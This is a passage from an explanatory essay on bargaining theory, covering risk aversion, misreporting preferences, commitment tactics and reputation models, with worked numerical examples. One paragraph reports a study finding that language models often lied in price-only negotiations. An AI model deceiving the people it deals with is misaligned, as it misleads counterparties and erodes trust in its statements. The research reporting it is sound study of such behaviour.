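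Suppose the $100 has to go to one person, and Ana and Ben are bargaining over each one's chance of winning it. If they don't agree, each gets $20, so agreeing means giving up a certain $20 for a gamble that may pay nothing. On a scale where $100 is worth 1, a certain $20 is worth 0.2 to Ana and √0.2, or about 0.45, to Ben, so Ben needs better odds than Ana to make the gamble worth taking. If p is Ana's chance of winning, the Nash solution maximises (p − 0.2)(1 − p − 0.45), which gives Ana a 38 per cent chance and Ben 62 per cent. Two risk-neutral people would get equal chances.

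*Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, separates two effects of greater risk aversion for a common family of utility functions. It weakens a person's bargaining position, which helps the other side. It also changes how much the parties have to gain from a deal, which can help or hurt the other side. If the agreement is safe, the other side always benefits. If the agreement is very risky and the fallback is safe, the gains from a deal can shrink so much that the other side loses. In insurance, both effects help the insurer, because a more fearful client is a weaker negotiator and has more to gain from being covered.

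Experiments broadly support the theory. *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1988) reports three that found both the usual disadvantage of caution and the exception. It adds that these effects may be smaller than those of focal points, which are settlements that stand out for some other reason, such as an even split. In *Bargaining with a residual claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2021), pairs bargained over an uncertain sum, with one person getting a fixed payment and the other whatever was left. The people who carried the risk got extra compensation for it, sometimes enough to make the risky sum better for them than a safe one. The model predicted that the most cautious of them would benefit most, but the less cautious did, because the people on fixed payments bargained weakly when the total was uncertain.

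### Claiming not to mind risk

When the parties are dividing a safe sum of money, Ben's best lie is to claim to be risk neutral, which raises his share under the Nash solution from $33 to $50. Crawford and Varian showed in 1979 that this is the best report whatever the other person reports, provided that nobody may claim to enjoy risk. It also guarantees him at least $50, because the Nash solution always gives each party at least half of the greatest gain it reports, and half of that gain is $50 for someone who reports being risk neutral.

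Suppose Ana and Ben both have square-root utilities. If both are honest, they get $50 each. If only one claims to be risk neutral, that person gets $67 and the honest one gets $33. If both claim it, they get $50 each again, so unlike in an arms race, neither loses anything. But a cautious person who tells the truth while the other lies gets $17 less than if both had been honest.

If Ana really is risk neutral, she can't counter Ben's lie with one of her own, because the truth is already the best report she can make. His lie costs her $17 compared with the honest settlement. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, points out that the procedure therefore favours the more cautious person, who has more room to lie. Misreporting also makes the questions about risk rather pointless, because the program splits the money in half after collecting both utility functions.

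Gómez doubts that people who are willing to lie would stop at claiming to be risk neutral. Ben's story about the train ticket, in which any sum below $60 is useless to him, goes further, because someone in that position would rather gamble on getting $60 than take a certain $50. If the program considers only certain splits, the Nash solution gives Ben $60. If it can also use lotteries, the solution gives him a 5/6 chance of $60 and otherwise nothing, which is $50 on average. If Ben already has his ticket, that is no better on average than a certain $50, and it is riskier.

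In Gómez's model, people may report any attitude to risk, and a coin toss decides who gets everything if their reports don't produce a convex feasible set. There is no longer a single best report. If Ana is risk-neutral and Ben has square-root utility, any split that gives Ana between $50 and $75 can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing only their own report. At $50 Ana would be just as happy with the coin toss, and at $75 Ben would be. The order of reporting also matters. If Ana can commit herself first to reporting that $75 is worth only half as much to her as $100, the guarantee of half her greatest reported gain becomes a guarantee of $75 unless Ben chooses the coin toss, which is worth only the same $25 to him that he would get from the split.

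Looking bold is not always wise either. Osborne studied a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in without knowing the other's attitude to risk. In that setting, a person may want to seem more cautious than they are.

### Feigning interest in what the other side wants

When a negotiation involves more than one thing, as most do, people can also lie about what they want. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a crate of apples and a crate of pears, and get nothing if they disagree. Each has 100 points to spread over the two crates, and a fraction of a crate is worth that fraction of its points. Ana's true values are 60 for the apples and 40 for the pears, while Ben's are 40 for the apples and 60 for the pears. If both are honest, the Nash solution gives Ana the apples and Ben the pears, so each person gets 60 points.

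Now suppose Ana reports 41 for the apples and 59 for the pears. She still appears slightly keener on apples than Ben, who gives them 40, so she still gets all of them. But the program now thinks they are worth only 41 points to her and gives her some of the pears as well. If t is her fraction of the pears, the Nash solution maximises

(41 + 59t) × 60(1 − t),

which is largest when t = 18/118, or about 0.15. By her true values, Ana gets 60 + 40 × 0.15, or about 66 points. Ben gets 60 × 0.85, or about 51.

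Ana has pretended to want the pears that Ben wants, so letting him have most of them now counts as a large concession, and the settlement compensates her for it. The table shows what happens when Ana makes other reports and Ben is honest. All payoffs use the true values.

| Ana's report (apples / pears) | Nash (Ana / Ben) | Kalai-Smorodinsky (Ana / Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 (honest) | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 |
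| 55 / 45 | 60 / 60 | 61.9 / 57.1 |
| 50 / 50 | 60 / 60 | 63.6 / 54.5 |
| 45 / 55 | 63.6 / 54.5 | 65.2 / 52.2 |
| 41 / 59 | 66.1 / 50.8 | 66.4 / 50.4 |
| 39 / 61 | 33.3 / 50 | 33.1 / 50.4 |

(Because everyone's points add up to 100, the egalitarian and equal-sacrifice solutions give the same results here as Kalai-Smorodinsky.)

Even a small lie helps under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but under the Nash solution Ana gains nothing until she claims to like pears more than apples, when she actually prefers apples. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) proves a general version of this contrast. If a rule gives everyone the same fraction of the value they place on all the goods together, you gain by understating the value of the goods you receive and overstating the value of those you don't. Under the Nash solution, small exaggerations about goods you don't receive make no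 difference. Lies about the goods you do receive can still help you, but whether to overstate or understate their value depends on everyone's preferences.

If Ben also misreports his preferences, both can lose. Suppose Ana reports 41 for the apples and 59 for the pears, while Ben reports 59 for the apples and 41 for the pears. The program gives Ana the pears and Ben the apples, so each gets 40 points instead of 60. If only one of them had lied, the honest one would have got about 51.

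Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that lying on both sides can also lead to a good outcome. In Sobel's model, two people divide any number of goods by reporting utility functions, which can't show a liking for risk, and saying how they want ties broken. Sobel compares this game with an imaginary market where each person starts with half of every good and buys the bundle they like best, at prices that make everything sell. Nobody can buy more than the whole supply of a good. Sobel proved that every outcome of this market, based on true preferences, is also an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

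In the fruit example, one such market has equal prices. Ana's half of each crate is worth one whole crate, so she buys the apples and Ben buys the pears. They can reach the same result by both reporting 50/50, with the tie broken the same way. Ana is guaranteed at least half of her reported points, so Ben has to leave her one crate's worth of fruit in total, whatever he reports. He can do no better with the rest than all the pears, which he already gets. Ana can't do better either, for the same reason. Although both misreport their preferences, each gets 60 points, as they would have by being honest.

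But Sobel's theorem doesn't determine which market outcome to expect. If apples cost two thirds as much as pears, Ana can buy all the apples and a sixth of the pears, which gives her about 67 points and Ben 50. That is also an equilibrium, and so is its mirror image. Still, in each of these markets Ana and Ben have equal budgets and could have bought each other's bundle, so neither envies the other.

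*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) shows that when two people are restricted to reporting a fixed value per unit of each good, as Ana and Ben do with their points, the only equilibria are these market outcomes. This holds for every rule that wastes nothing and leaves nobody worse off than disagreement, and it extends to larger groups under an extra condition on preferences. Without this restriction on reports, an equilibrium may even be wasteful. So a points system can be a sensible way to collect preferences even if the designer expects people to misreport them.

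### What limits the lies

The last row of the table shows the main danger for a liar. If Ana underestimates how much Ben likes apples and reports 39 instead of 41, she loses the apples altogether and gets about 33 points, little more than half of what honesty would have given her. Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023) note in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* that a successful lie generally requires hard-to-get information about the other people and a calculation that may not be simple. They also show that when a rule divides goods by maximising the product of people's utilities, with no deal worth zero to everyone, a lie can at most double the liar's utility, even if the liar knows everything. The paper gives another rule, for two people dividing a single good whose parts they value differently, that prevents envy and limits the gain from lying to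 a third.

Asking people simpler questions doesn't remove the incentive to lie. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) gives an example in which people can say only whether they want each item, and a false answer raises the liar's utility under the Nash solution from 0.5 to 0.55. Some rules do make lying useless, but they have a drawback that becomes clearer when AI systems combine many people's preferences.

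AI may make it easier to learn what the other side wants, but using that knowledge is a separate skill. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tested language-model agents that bargained over several attributes of a deal. Agents told their partner's preferences understood them accurately and early, yet didn't reliably get better deals. The informed side often made the concessions for which it got less in return, and the opening offers influenced the final agreements more than the parties' actual preferences did. These results should only partly reassure someone designing a program with a fixed formula. Once Ana knows Ben's numbers and the formula, she can find her best report with a few lines of algebra, which is easier than haggling over many turns.

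Lies are also riskier when the other side can check them. Ben's inbox, for example, would disprove his claim about the train ticket. *PieArena* (2026), which tested language models in realistic negotiations, found that they often lied more when price was the only issue than when there were several. With only price to negotiate, the rate rose from 6.4 to 46.8 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini-high and from 23.3 to 50.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is probably because arguments about price alone tend to rest on claims about costs, deadlines or rival offers, which the other side can't verify. Both models date from 2025, so the rates may be different now, but such claims are still hard to check.

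Tastes are harder to check than tickets, especially tastes for things a person never receives. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* points out that this makes it easy to exaggerate the value of those things without being caught. This is a practical argument for the Nash solution over Kalai-Smorodinsky in this kind of problem, because such exaggerations don't change the Nash solution as long as they are small.

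Repeated dealings make some of these lies easier to catch. If Ana and Ben share fruit every week, he may notice her pears going bad in the bowl. A program could also give each of them a fixed number of points for the whole year, so that exaggerating how much she likes pears this week would leave Ana with fewer points for things she really wants later. But after a few months of honest reports from Ben, she would know almost exactly how much he likes apples, which is what she needs to know to choose 41 and not 39.

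## Binding oneself to a demand

Ana would know Ben's story about the train ticket was false if she saw his inbox. A true story would pass any check, so a bargainer who wants to be believed may do better to change the facts than to lie about them. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains how. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

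The buyer gets the better price by giving up the freedom to pay more. A bargainer who can retreat may have to, and removing that option leaves the last decision to the other side. In Schelling's words, "weakness is often strength". He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

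Few people bet on house prices, but other devices have the same effect. A company's board can authorise an agent to pay at most $16,000, and then not meet again for months. American negotiators are in a firmer position when a law limits what they can concede and Congress won't be back in time to change it. Union leaders who want a wage of $2, and expect an offer of $1.60, may tell their members that the company can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. They would then risk their own jobs by giving way, and management can see this.

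A union that deals with many employers can also say that a concession to one would weaken it against the others, which an employer with one plant and one union can't. Basing a demand on a principle also makes it more believable. It is hard to believe that a union would refuse to move from $2.07½ to $2.02¼, but easier to believe that it won't give up cost-of-living increases, which may happen to come to $2.07½.

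### Visible, believable and first

A commitment is useless if the other side doesn't learn of it in time. Schelling imagines a society where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If two people there know each other's limits, whoever first makes an offer with these words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. But suppose they bargain by post, and the words bind the writer as soon as the letter is signed. Their letters may cross, and if their demands are incompatible, there is no sale. It then helps if the other side knows you can't be reached, since no letter can arrive in time to stop you from committing yourself.

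The other side must also believe that the commitment will hold, whether it is real or a pretence. Even the bet on the house has a weakness, because the third party collects $5,000 only if the buyer pays more than $16,000. The seller can therefore offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise. Ana's contract to pay her brother $500 if she accepts less than $70 has the same flaw. Ben could pay the brother $5 to tear it up and then bargain with Ana as before. The contract would be stronger if her brother were hard to reach, or if she had signed similar contracts with a dozen relatives.

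There are other ways to loosen a commitment. If talks are secret, a negotiator has no public to disappoint. Adding fringe benefits to a wage deal makes it harder to tell whether the union got its $2. A negotiator can also help the other side explain a concession as consistent with its original pledge.

The same devices can give Ana a reason to carry out her threat to scratch the car if Ben refuses her terms. Schelling suggests dividing a threat into small steps to make it more believable. For example, a donor can credibly threaten to cut aid a little after each misuse of funds, even if nobody would believe a threat to end it altogether. Ben can defend himself by binding himself first or by making himself impossible to reach, but neither works once Ana has committed herself and told him so. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and countries had no simple, universal way to make such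 commitments, which software may now help to provide.

### Demands made at the same time

If neither person can be sure of committing first, the outcome is harder to predict. Nash's 1953 paper contains a simple model of this problem, now known as the Nash demand game. Ana and Ben each write down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to $100 or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing.

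Any two demands that add up to exactly $100 are an equilibrium, such as 50/50, 70/30 or 99/1. At 70/30, Ben would lose his $30 by asking for $31, and would lose a dollar by asking for $29. Both demanding $100 and getting nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing only their own demand. The game therefore gives almost no basis for predicting how they will divide the money.

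Nash narrowed the possibilities by making the players slightly unsure how much there was to divide. Asking for another dollar then increases the risk that the demands will add up to more than the total. The added risk is the same whoever asks for the dollar, but the player with the larger demand has more to lose. When the players are dividing money, only equal demands balance the extra dollar against the extra risk for both. More generally, this method selects the Nash solution. Rasmusen (2020) reaches an even split by similar reasoning in *Back to Bargaining Basics*.

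If Ana and Ben can only insist on $70 or take whatever the other leaves, the game resembles Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each does best by holding firm while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way. A driver who is visibly going too fast to stop forces the other to swerve, but if both drivers do this, they crash.

### Commitments that sometimes fail

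*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* lists only a handful of formal models of such tactics from the 50 years after Schelling's work. In the earliest, Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, both parties announce demands, and each then privately learns the penalty it would face for backing down. If the demands conflict, each decides whether to stick to its own or accept the other's.

Crawford showed that both sides may commit themselves and miss a deal that would have benefited both. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) points out a more surprising part of the result, that every equilibrium involves some chance of deadlock if high costs of backing down are unlikely. Each side may be tempted to make a large demand because the other will probably be able to give way, but occasionally backing down is too costly for both.

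A small model shows how the reliability of commitments matters. Ana and Ben each choose whether to try to commit to demanding $70 or stay flexible. Each attempt fails with probability q, independently of the other, and a person whose attempt fails remains flexible. Two flexible people get $50 each. If only one person is committed, that person gets $70 and the other gets $30. If both are committed, neither gets anything.

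Suppose q = 0.7 and both attempt to commit. Both commitments hold with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, and the talks end in deadlock. There is a 21 per cent chance that only Ana's holds, a 21 per cent chance that only Ben's does, and a 49 per cent chance that both fail. Ana's expected payoff is

0.09 × 0 + 0.21 × 70 + 0.21 × 30 + 0.49 × 50 = $45.50.

The table compares this with her other possible payoffs, and with what she would get if commitments never failed.

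| Ana's choice | Ben attempts to commit | Ben stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to commit, q = 0.7 | $45.50 | $56 |
| Stay flexible, q = 0.7 | $44 | $50 |
| Attempt to commit, q = 0 | $0 | $70 |
| Stay flexible, q = 0 | $30 | $50 |

At q = 0.7, committing is dominant for both Ana and Ben, meaning that each does better by committing whatever the other does. Both therefore try to commit and get $45.50 each, although they would get $50 each if both stayed flexible.

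At q = 0, the game is Chicken. In one equilibrium Ana commits and Ben stays flexible, which gives them $70 and $30 with no deadlock. In another, their roles are reversed. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each commits with a probability p that leaves the other indifferent between committing and staying flexible:

70(1 − p) = 50(1 − p) + 30p.

The solution is p = 0.4. Each person then expects $42. The probability that both commit, which causes deadlock, is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

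The same reasoning works for other values of q. Holding out for $70 is worthwhile only if the chance that the other person is firmly committed is below 40 per cent. If q is above 0.6, that chance can't reach 40 per cent even if the other person always attempts to commit, so attempting to commit is dominant. If q is below 0.6, in the mixed equilibrium each person attempts to commit just often enough to bring that chance to 40 per cent.

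| Chance of failure, q | Equilibrium | Expected payoffs (Ana / Ben) | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Both attempt to commit | $49.50 / $49.50 | 1% |
| 0.7 | Both attempt to commit | $45.50 / $45.50 | 9% |
| 0.3 | Mixed | $42 / $42 | 16% |
| 0.3 | Only Ana attempts to commit | $64 / $36 | 0% |
| 0 | Mixed | $42 / $42 | 16% |
| 0 | Only Ana commits | $70 / $30 | 0% |

As q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, commitments become more reliable and the chance of deadlock rises from 1 to 16 per cent. Below 0.6, the effect of q depends on which equilibrium Ana and Ben play. If they play the mixed equilibrium, the chance of deadlock stays at 16 per cent however reliable commitments become. If both know that only Ana will commit, there is no deadlock, and more reliable commitments give her more of the money.

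The larger the demand, the wider the range of q for which committing is dominant. With a demand of $90 instead of $70, committing is dominant whenever q is above 0.2, and with a demand of $100, whenever q is above zero. In a 2008 model, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen let bargainers choose any demand. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports that in this model both sides try to commit to the whole sum if attempts can fail. Someone who stays flexible against a firm demand for everything gets nothing, so they have little to lose by making the same demand, and they gain if the other side's attempt fails. If each attempt failed 10 per cent of the time, Ana and Ben would deadlock 81 per cent of the time and expect only $9.50 each.

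In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, committing also has a small cost. If attempts never fail, a bargainer gains nothing by paying that cost against someone who is sure to demand everything, so the model also has outcomes in which one side commits and takes the whole sum.

### Half of 12 euros

People have been much less greedy in the laboratory. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students divide €12 in pairs over 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. One person, the proposer, suggested a division, and the other, the responder, set the minimum they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first visibly and irrevocably commit to a minimum. In another, both could commit at the same time.

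A responder who cared only about money should have demanded €10, which would leave the proposer with the same €2 as no deal. None demanded that much, and the average commitment by responders was about €6.40. When both sides could commit, almost everyone had settled on €5 or €6 by the later rounds. By the end, agreement was more than 20 percentage points more likely in both of these versions than in the version without commitments. Responders' estimated earnings rose from about €3.60 to about €6, while proposers' earnings hardly changed, so most of the responders' gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed.

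Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities fit these results best. A moderate commitment protects the responder from a very low offer and still leaves the proposer with reasonable options. The $70 model leaves out commitments to an even split, which most people in the experiment chose, though half of €12 is also an easy number to agree on. Two countries in a border dispute may each commit to a line they see as fair and still deadlock.

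### When backing down has a price

Whether a commitment holds may also depend on the demands themselves. In Dutta's (2023) model, set out in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Ana and Ben announce demands at the same time. If their demands are incompatible, each can stick to their own or accept what the other has left them. Accepting carries a penalty that grows with the amount conceded, which might represent angry voters, a clause in a negotiator's contract or a loss of face. If neither gives way, they try again in the next round, but the delay makes the money worth less to them.

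Suppose the penalty is $9 for each dollar conceded, a round's delay costs 10 per cent of the money's value, and Ana and Ben expect to split the $100 95/5. Ben can do better by asking for $5.50. If Ana concedes the extra 50 cents, she gets $94.50 minus a $4.50 penalty, or $90. Waiting a round for the expected split would be worth only $85.50 to her, so she concedes. Ben wouldn't back down, because he would get $5 minus the same $4.50 penalty, or 50 cents, while waiting is worth $4.50 to him. He is more firmly committed than Ana because the penalty would take most of his small share.

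This trick doesn't work against a 50/50 split. If Ben asks for slightly more than $50, any excess small enough for Ana to concede is also small enough for him to give up. The equilibrium can therefore be one in which he backs down and gains nothing by asking.

Dutta uses renegotiation-proof equilibria to describe bargainers who know each other well. In these equilibria, the parties never follow a plan if both would prefer one they would follow after a different history of offers. They agree in the first round. If they are equally patient and both pay a penalty of k dollars for each dollar conceded, the ratio of Ben's share to Ana's must lie between k/(1 + k) and (1 + k)/k. When k is 1, Ana can get anything from about $33 to $67. When k is 9, the range is about $47 to $53, and it narrows toward $50 as k grows. Neither party pays the penalty, because neither makes a demand they later have to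 abandon.

When the parties differ, the split tends towards Kalai's proportional solution, the efficient agreement at which the parties' gains have a fixed ratio. The egalitarian solution is the version in which the ratio is one to one. In Dutta's model, when money is worth the same to both people, the ratio is

x₁/x₂ = (k₁/k₂) × (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁),

where k₁ and k₂ are the penalties per dollar conceded, and δ₁ and δ₂ are what a dollar in the next round is worth to each party now. If backing down costs Ana twice as much as Ben and they are equally patient, she gets about $67. She gets the same if their penalties are equal but a round's delay costs her 5 per cent and him 10.

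The ratio applies to the parties' payoffs rather than to the goods they divide. Dutta borrows an example from Kalai in which two people with equal penalties and patience divide 100 chips. One can cash each chip for $3 and the other for $1. The first gets 25 chips and the second gets 75, so each receives $75. The Nash solution would give them 50 chips each.

In Dutta's model, commitment doesn't always cause waste. Even when retreat is extremely costly, two people can agree immediately and share the full $100, and the commitments affect only how they split it. Ellingsen and Miettinen reach a bleaker result partly because the chance that a commitment holds in their model doesn't depend on the demands, whereas in Dutta's model a moderate demand can make it easier for the other side to retreat.

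But this result depends heavily on the assumption of renegotiation-proofness, which rules out plans that both parties would want to abandon. In every equilibrium that Dutta considers, the parties either agree at once or stall for a time and then divide everything, so ruling out those plans also rules out delay. Strangers may find it harder to coordinate in this way. With the $9 penalty and the 10 per cent cost of delay, there is another equilibrium in which both demand the full $100 for 16 rounds before splitting it evenly. By then, the $100 is worth less than $19 to them. Higher penalties allow longer delays, so stronger commitments can make the worst outcomes worse while narrowing the range of immediate agreements.

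The model also assumes that the penalty applies only within a round, so a negotiator whose demand failed can ask for less in the next round without penalty. Dutta cites talks between Canada and the United States in the 1980s about Arctic waters. Canada's public claim to sovereignty left it little room to compromise at first, but in a later round its negotiators sidestepped the issue and in effect retreated from the claim. Retreating would have been harder if voters had remembered the original demand and punished any later settlement that fell short of it.

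In larger groups, the effect of committing to a demand depends on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models groups whose members can declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than a chosen amount. Each declaration binds only with some probability. If everyone has to agree, there is always an inefficient equilibrium, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to bind. If a majority can decide, every equilibrium is efficient, probably because the others can leave out a member who demands too much.

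## Building a reputation for stubbornness

The bargainers discussed so far bound themselves by taking some action, such as placing a bet or making a public pledge. It is easier to pretend to be stubborn. If a few people really never give in, anyone else can behave as they do, and at first the other side can't tell the difference. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) model what happens when both sides can do this. They find that, in their model, even a tiny chance that someone is truly obstinate changes how everyone else bargains.

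### One person in a hundred

Ana and Ben are dividing the $100 again, and they get nothing if they never agree. Suppose 1 per cent of people are obstinate types, who always demand $70 and reject anything less. The other 99 per cent are flexible and want as much money as possible, as soon as possible. Ana and Ben each know their own type but not the other's. Abreu and Gul call the obstinate types irrational, though such people may just be following a rule of thumb or a local convention.

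Flexible people copy the demands of obstinate ones. If every flexible person asked for about $50 instead, anyone who demanded $70 would have to be obstinate, and a flexible Ben would take the remaining $30 at once because he could never get more. But then a flexible Ana could get $70 just by asking for it. Once all flexible people make the obstinate demand, Ben learns very little from hearing it, so he has reason to wait and see whether Ana will back down.

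Suppose Ana and Ben each demand $70, which leaves $30 for the other. If Ana proposed a compromise, she would reveal that she is flexible, because an obstinate person would never propose one. Ben might still be obstinate, and he would have every reason to keep looking that way. *Lecture 12* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains why Ana could then do no better than accept $30 immediately. If Ben kept insisting on $70, she would eventually become convinced that he is obstinate and give in by some date. Just before that date, she would have almost nothing to gain by resisting, because Ben could get his $70 by waiting a moment longer. She should therefore give in a little earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to the start.

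If people can revise their offers quickly, softening a demand is as bad as surrendering. Bargaining becomes a war of attrition, in which each side chooses only how long to hold out. The outcome doesn't depend on who makes offers when. Wolitzky notes that it would be the same if one party could make offers 100 times as often as the other. But the argument assumes that obstinate types behave simply. Abreu and Gul warn that it may fail if, for example, some people demand $70 but would quietly take $56.

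### The pace of giving way

Let a₁ and a₂ now stand for the shares of the total that Ana and Ben demand, rather than their ideal payoffs. Their discount rates, r₁ and r₂, measure how fast money loses value to them while they wait. Suppose both rates are 0.1 a week.

Ben can have $30 now. Waiting another week costs him about a tenth of that, or $3. In return, Ana may give way during the week, and he would then get $70 instead of $30, a gain of $40. Waiting is worth exactly what it costs if the chance of her giving way is 3/40, or 7.5 per cent a week. If it were any lower, a flexible Ben would give up immediately, and if it were higher, he would never give up while it lasted. For the contest to continue with both sides unsure, Ana's rate of giving way, λ₁, has to balance his gain against his cost:

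λ₁(a₁ + a₂ − 1) = r₂(1 − a₁).

Rearranging gives

λ₁ = r₂(1 − a₁)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1).

With both demands at 0.7, this is 0.1 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.075. Swapping the subscripts gives Ben's rate, which is the same here. Ana's rate depends on Ben's impatience, not her own, because it has to leave Ben indifferent. It is also an average over everyone who might be in her position, and obstinate people never give way, so the flexible ones have to give way at a rate slightly above 7.5 per cent a week.

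When both sides give way at this pace, half of these disputes end within five weeks. A flexible person is willing to give up at the start and take $30, so they also expect $30 from fighting on. Together, Ana and Ben expect $60 of the $100, and delay destroys the other $40. Abreu and Gul show that when two equally patient people demand the same share, a, and are equally likely to be obstinate, they lose slightly more than 2a − 1 of the total. If both demanded $90, they would lose over $80. The two sides almost always agree eventually, because the talks go on forever only if both are obstinate, which happens in one of every 10,000 disputes.

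### Two reputations in a race

The longer Ana holds out, the more reason Ben has to think that she will never give in. If the chance that she is obstinate starts at z₁, it reaches z₁e^(λ₁t) after t weeks. Starting from 1 per cent and growing at 0.075 a week, it doubles about every nine weeks. It is about 4.5 per cent after 20 weeks and 20 per cent after 40. It reaches certainty at

T₁ = −ln z₁/λ₁,

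which is about 61 weeks.

When both demand $70, their reputations reach certainty at the same moment. This must always happen in equilibrium. Suppose Ana's reputation reached certainty first. A flexible Ben would then know that waiting was pointless and give up immediately. But a flexible Ana would foresee this and refuse to give way in the days before it, so she couldn't have been giving way at a steady rate.

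If one reputation grows more slowly than the other, its owner has to make up the difference at the start. Suppose Ana demands $60 and Ben $80. Her reputation grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.4 = 0.1, and his at 0.1 × 0.2/0.4 = 0.05. Hers would take 46 weeks to reach certainty, and his would take 92. To get there in 46 weeks, his has to start at 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Ben therefore gives way immediately with a probability of 90 per cent. Out of 100 people in his position, 90 give way immediately, and one of the remaining ten is obstinate.

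In general, if Ben's reputation takes longer to build than Ana's, he gives way at the start with probability 1 − z₂e^(λ₂T₁). Here that probability is 0.9, so a flexible Ana expects 0.9 × $60 + 0.1 × $20 = $56, while a flexible Ben expects $40.

Ben is at a disadvantage because he demands more. He has offered Ana only $20, so she loses little by waiting, and even a small chance that he will give way is enough to keep her waiting. Holding out is evidence of stubbornness only if flexible people in the same position would often have given up by now. Flexible people who demand $80 seldom give up in any particular week, so Ana learns little about Ben when he holds out for another one. His large demand therefore slows the growth of his own reputation for stubbornness more than it slows the growth of hers.

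The table shows what happens when Ana makes other demands while Ben demands $80, assuming that each of them starts with a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate, whatever they demand.

| Ana's demand | Weeks to certainty (Ana / Ben) | Who gives way at the start | Expected payoffs if flexible (Ana / Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 28 / 69 | Ben, 94% | $48 / $50 |
| $60 | 46 / 92 | Ben, 90% | $56 / $40 |
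| $70 | 77 / 115 | Ben, 78% | $59 / $30 |
| $80 | 138 / 138 | Neither | $20 / $20 |
| $90 | 322 / 161 | Ana, 90% | $20 / $73 |

Ana does best by asking for about $68, somewhat less than Ben asks for. Once she matches his demand, she gets only the $20 he has offered her. Ben has the same incentive to undercut her. If he expects her to ask for $70, he gets about $51 by asking for $60, but only $30 by asking for $80.

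### Why moderate demands win

If obstinate people come in several kinds, a flexible person must also choose which kind to copy. Suppose one person in 100 always insists on $70. If all the flexible people ask for $70 too, the chance that someone making that demand is obstinate is about 1 per cent. If only a tenth of them do, it is about 9 per cent. A popular pose is therefore less convincing, so flexible people spread themselves over several demands until all the demands they use are equally profitable. Abreu and Gul prove that this leaves only one possible distribution of outcomes.

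The advantage of a moderate demand grows as obstinate people become rarer. When Ana asks for $60 and Ben asks for $80, Ben gives way immediately 90 per cent of the time if one person in 100 is obstinate, 99 per cent of the time if it is one in 10,000, and 99.9 per cent if it is one in a million. When hardly anyone is obstinate, small differences in how fast reputations grow have a long time to add up, so the person whose reputation grows more slowly almost always gives up at once.

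In this limit, Ana can be sure of winning the race by demanding a share of

r₂/(r₁ + r₂),

whatever incompatible demand Ben makes. Ben can be equally sure of r₁/(r₁ + r₂). The two shares add up to the whole $100, so neither can get more, and they agree without delay. Equally patient people get $50 each. If Ben's discount rate is twice Ana's, she gets about $67. The economist Ariel Rubinstein found the same split in 1982 for two fully flexible people who take turns making rapid offers, and Dutta's model also approaches it when backing down costs both people the same and each round is short.

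To reach this split, people need a believable moderate demand to copy. If every obstinate person asks for $70, and Ana and Ben are alike in every other way, their reputations grow equally fast and they waste $40, however rare obstinate people are. This result depends on Ana and Ben being so alike. If Ben were slightly less patient than Ana, his reputation would grow more slowly, and as obstinate people became rarer he would become almost certain to give way at the start.

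In Abreu and Gul's model, stubbornness works best when the demand is moderate. Bargainers must first convince the other side that they won't back down, and those who ask for nearly everything take too long to do so. Ellingsen and Miettinen's bargainers, described in the previous section, commit themselves to the entire sum and often deadlock.

A strong enough advantage elsewhere can outweigh this. If Ben hardly minds waiting and Ana minds a great deal, he can get close to the greediest demand that obstinate people make. A reputation from earlier dealings also helps, but less than one might expect, because only the logarithm of z affects the race. If Ana demands $60 and Ben demands $80, Ben would have to start with a 10 per cent chance of being obstinate, against Ana's 1 per cent, to draw level.

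In a 2012 paper, Wolitzky asked what a bargainer could secure without knowing what the other side expects, assuming only that the other side responds sensibly. With one chance in 1,000 of being committed, the answer is 13 per cent of the total, and the best demand is one that rises over time to make up for the delay. That is a poor result compared with half, but a large return on so small a chance. Jack Fanning added an uncertain deadline in 2016. Agreements then come mostly at the very beginning or just before time runs out, with a lull in between, and Wolitzky finds this pattern realistic. (Fanning later added a mediator who exchanges private messages with each side.)

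### Having somewhere else to go

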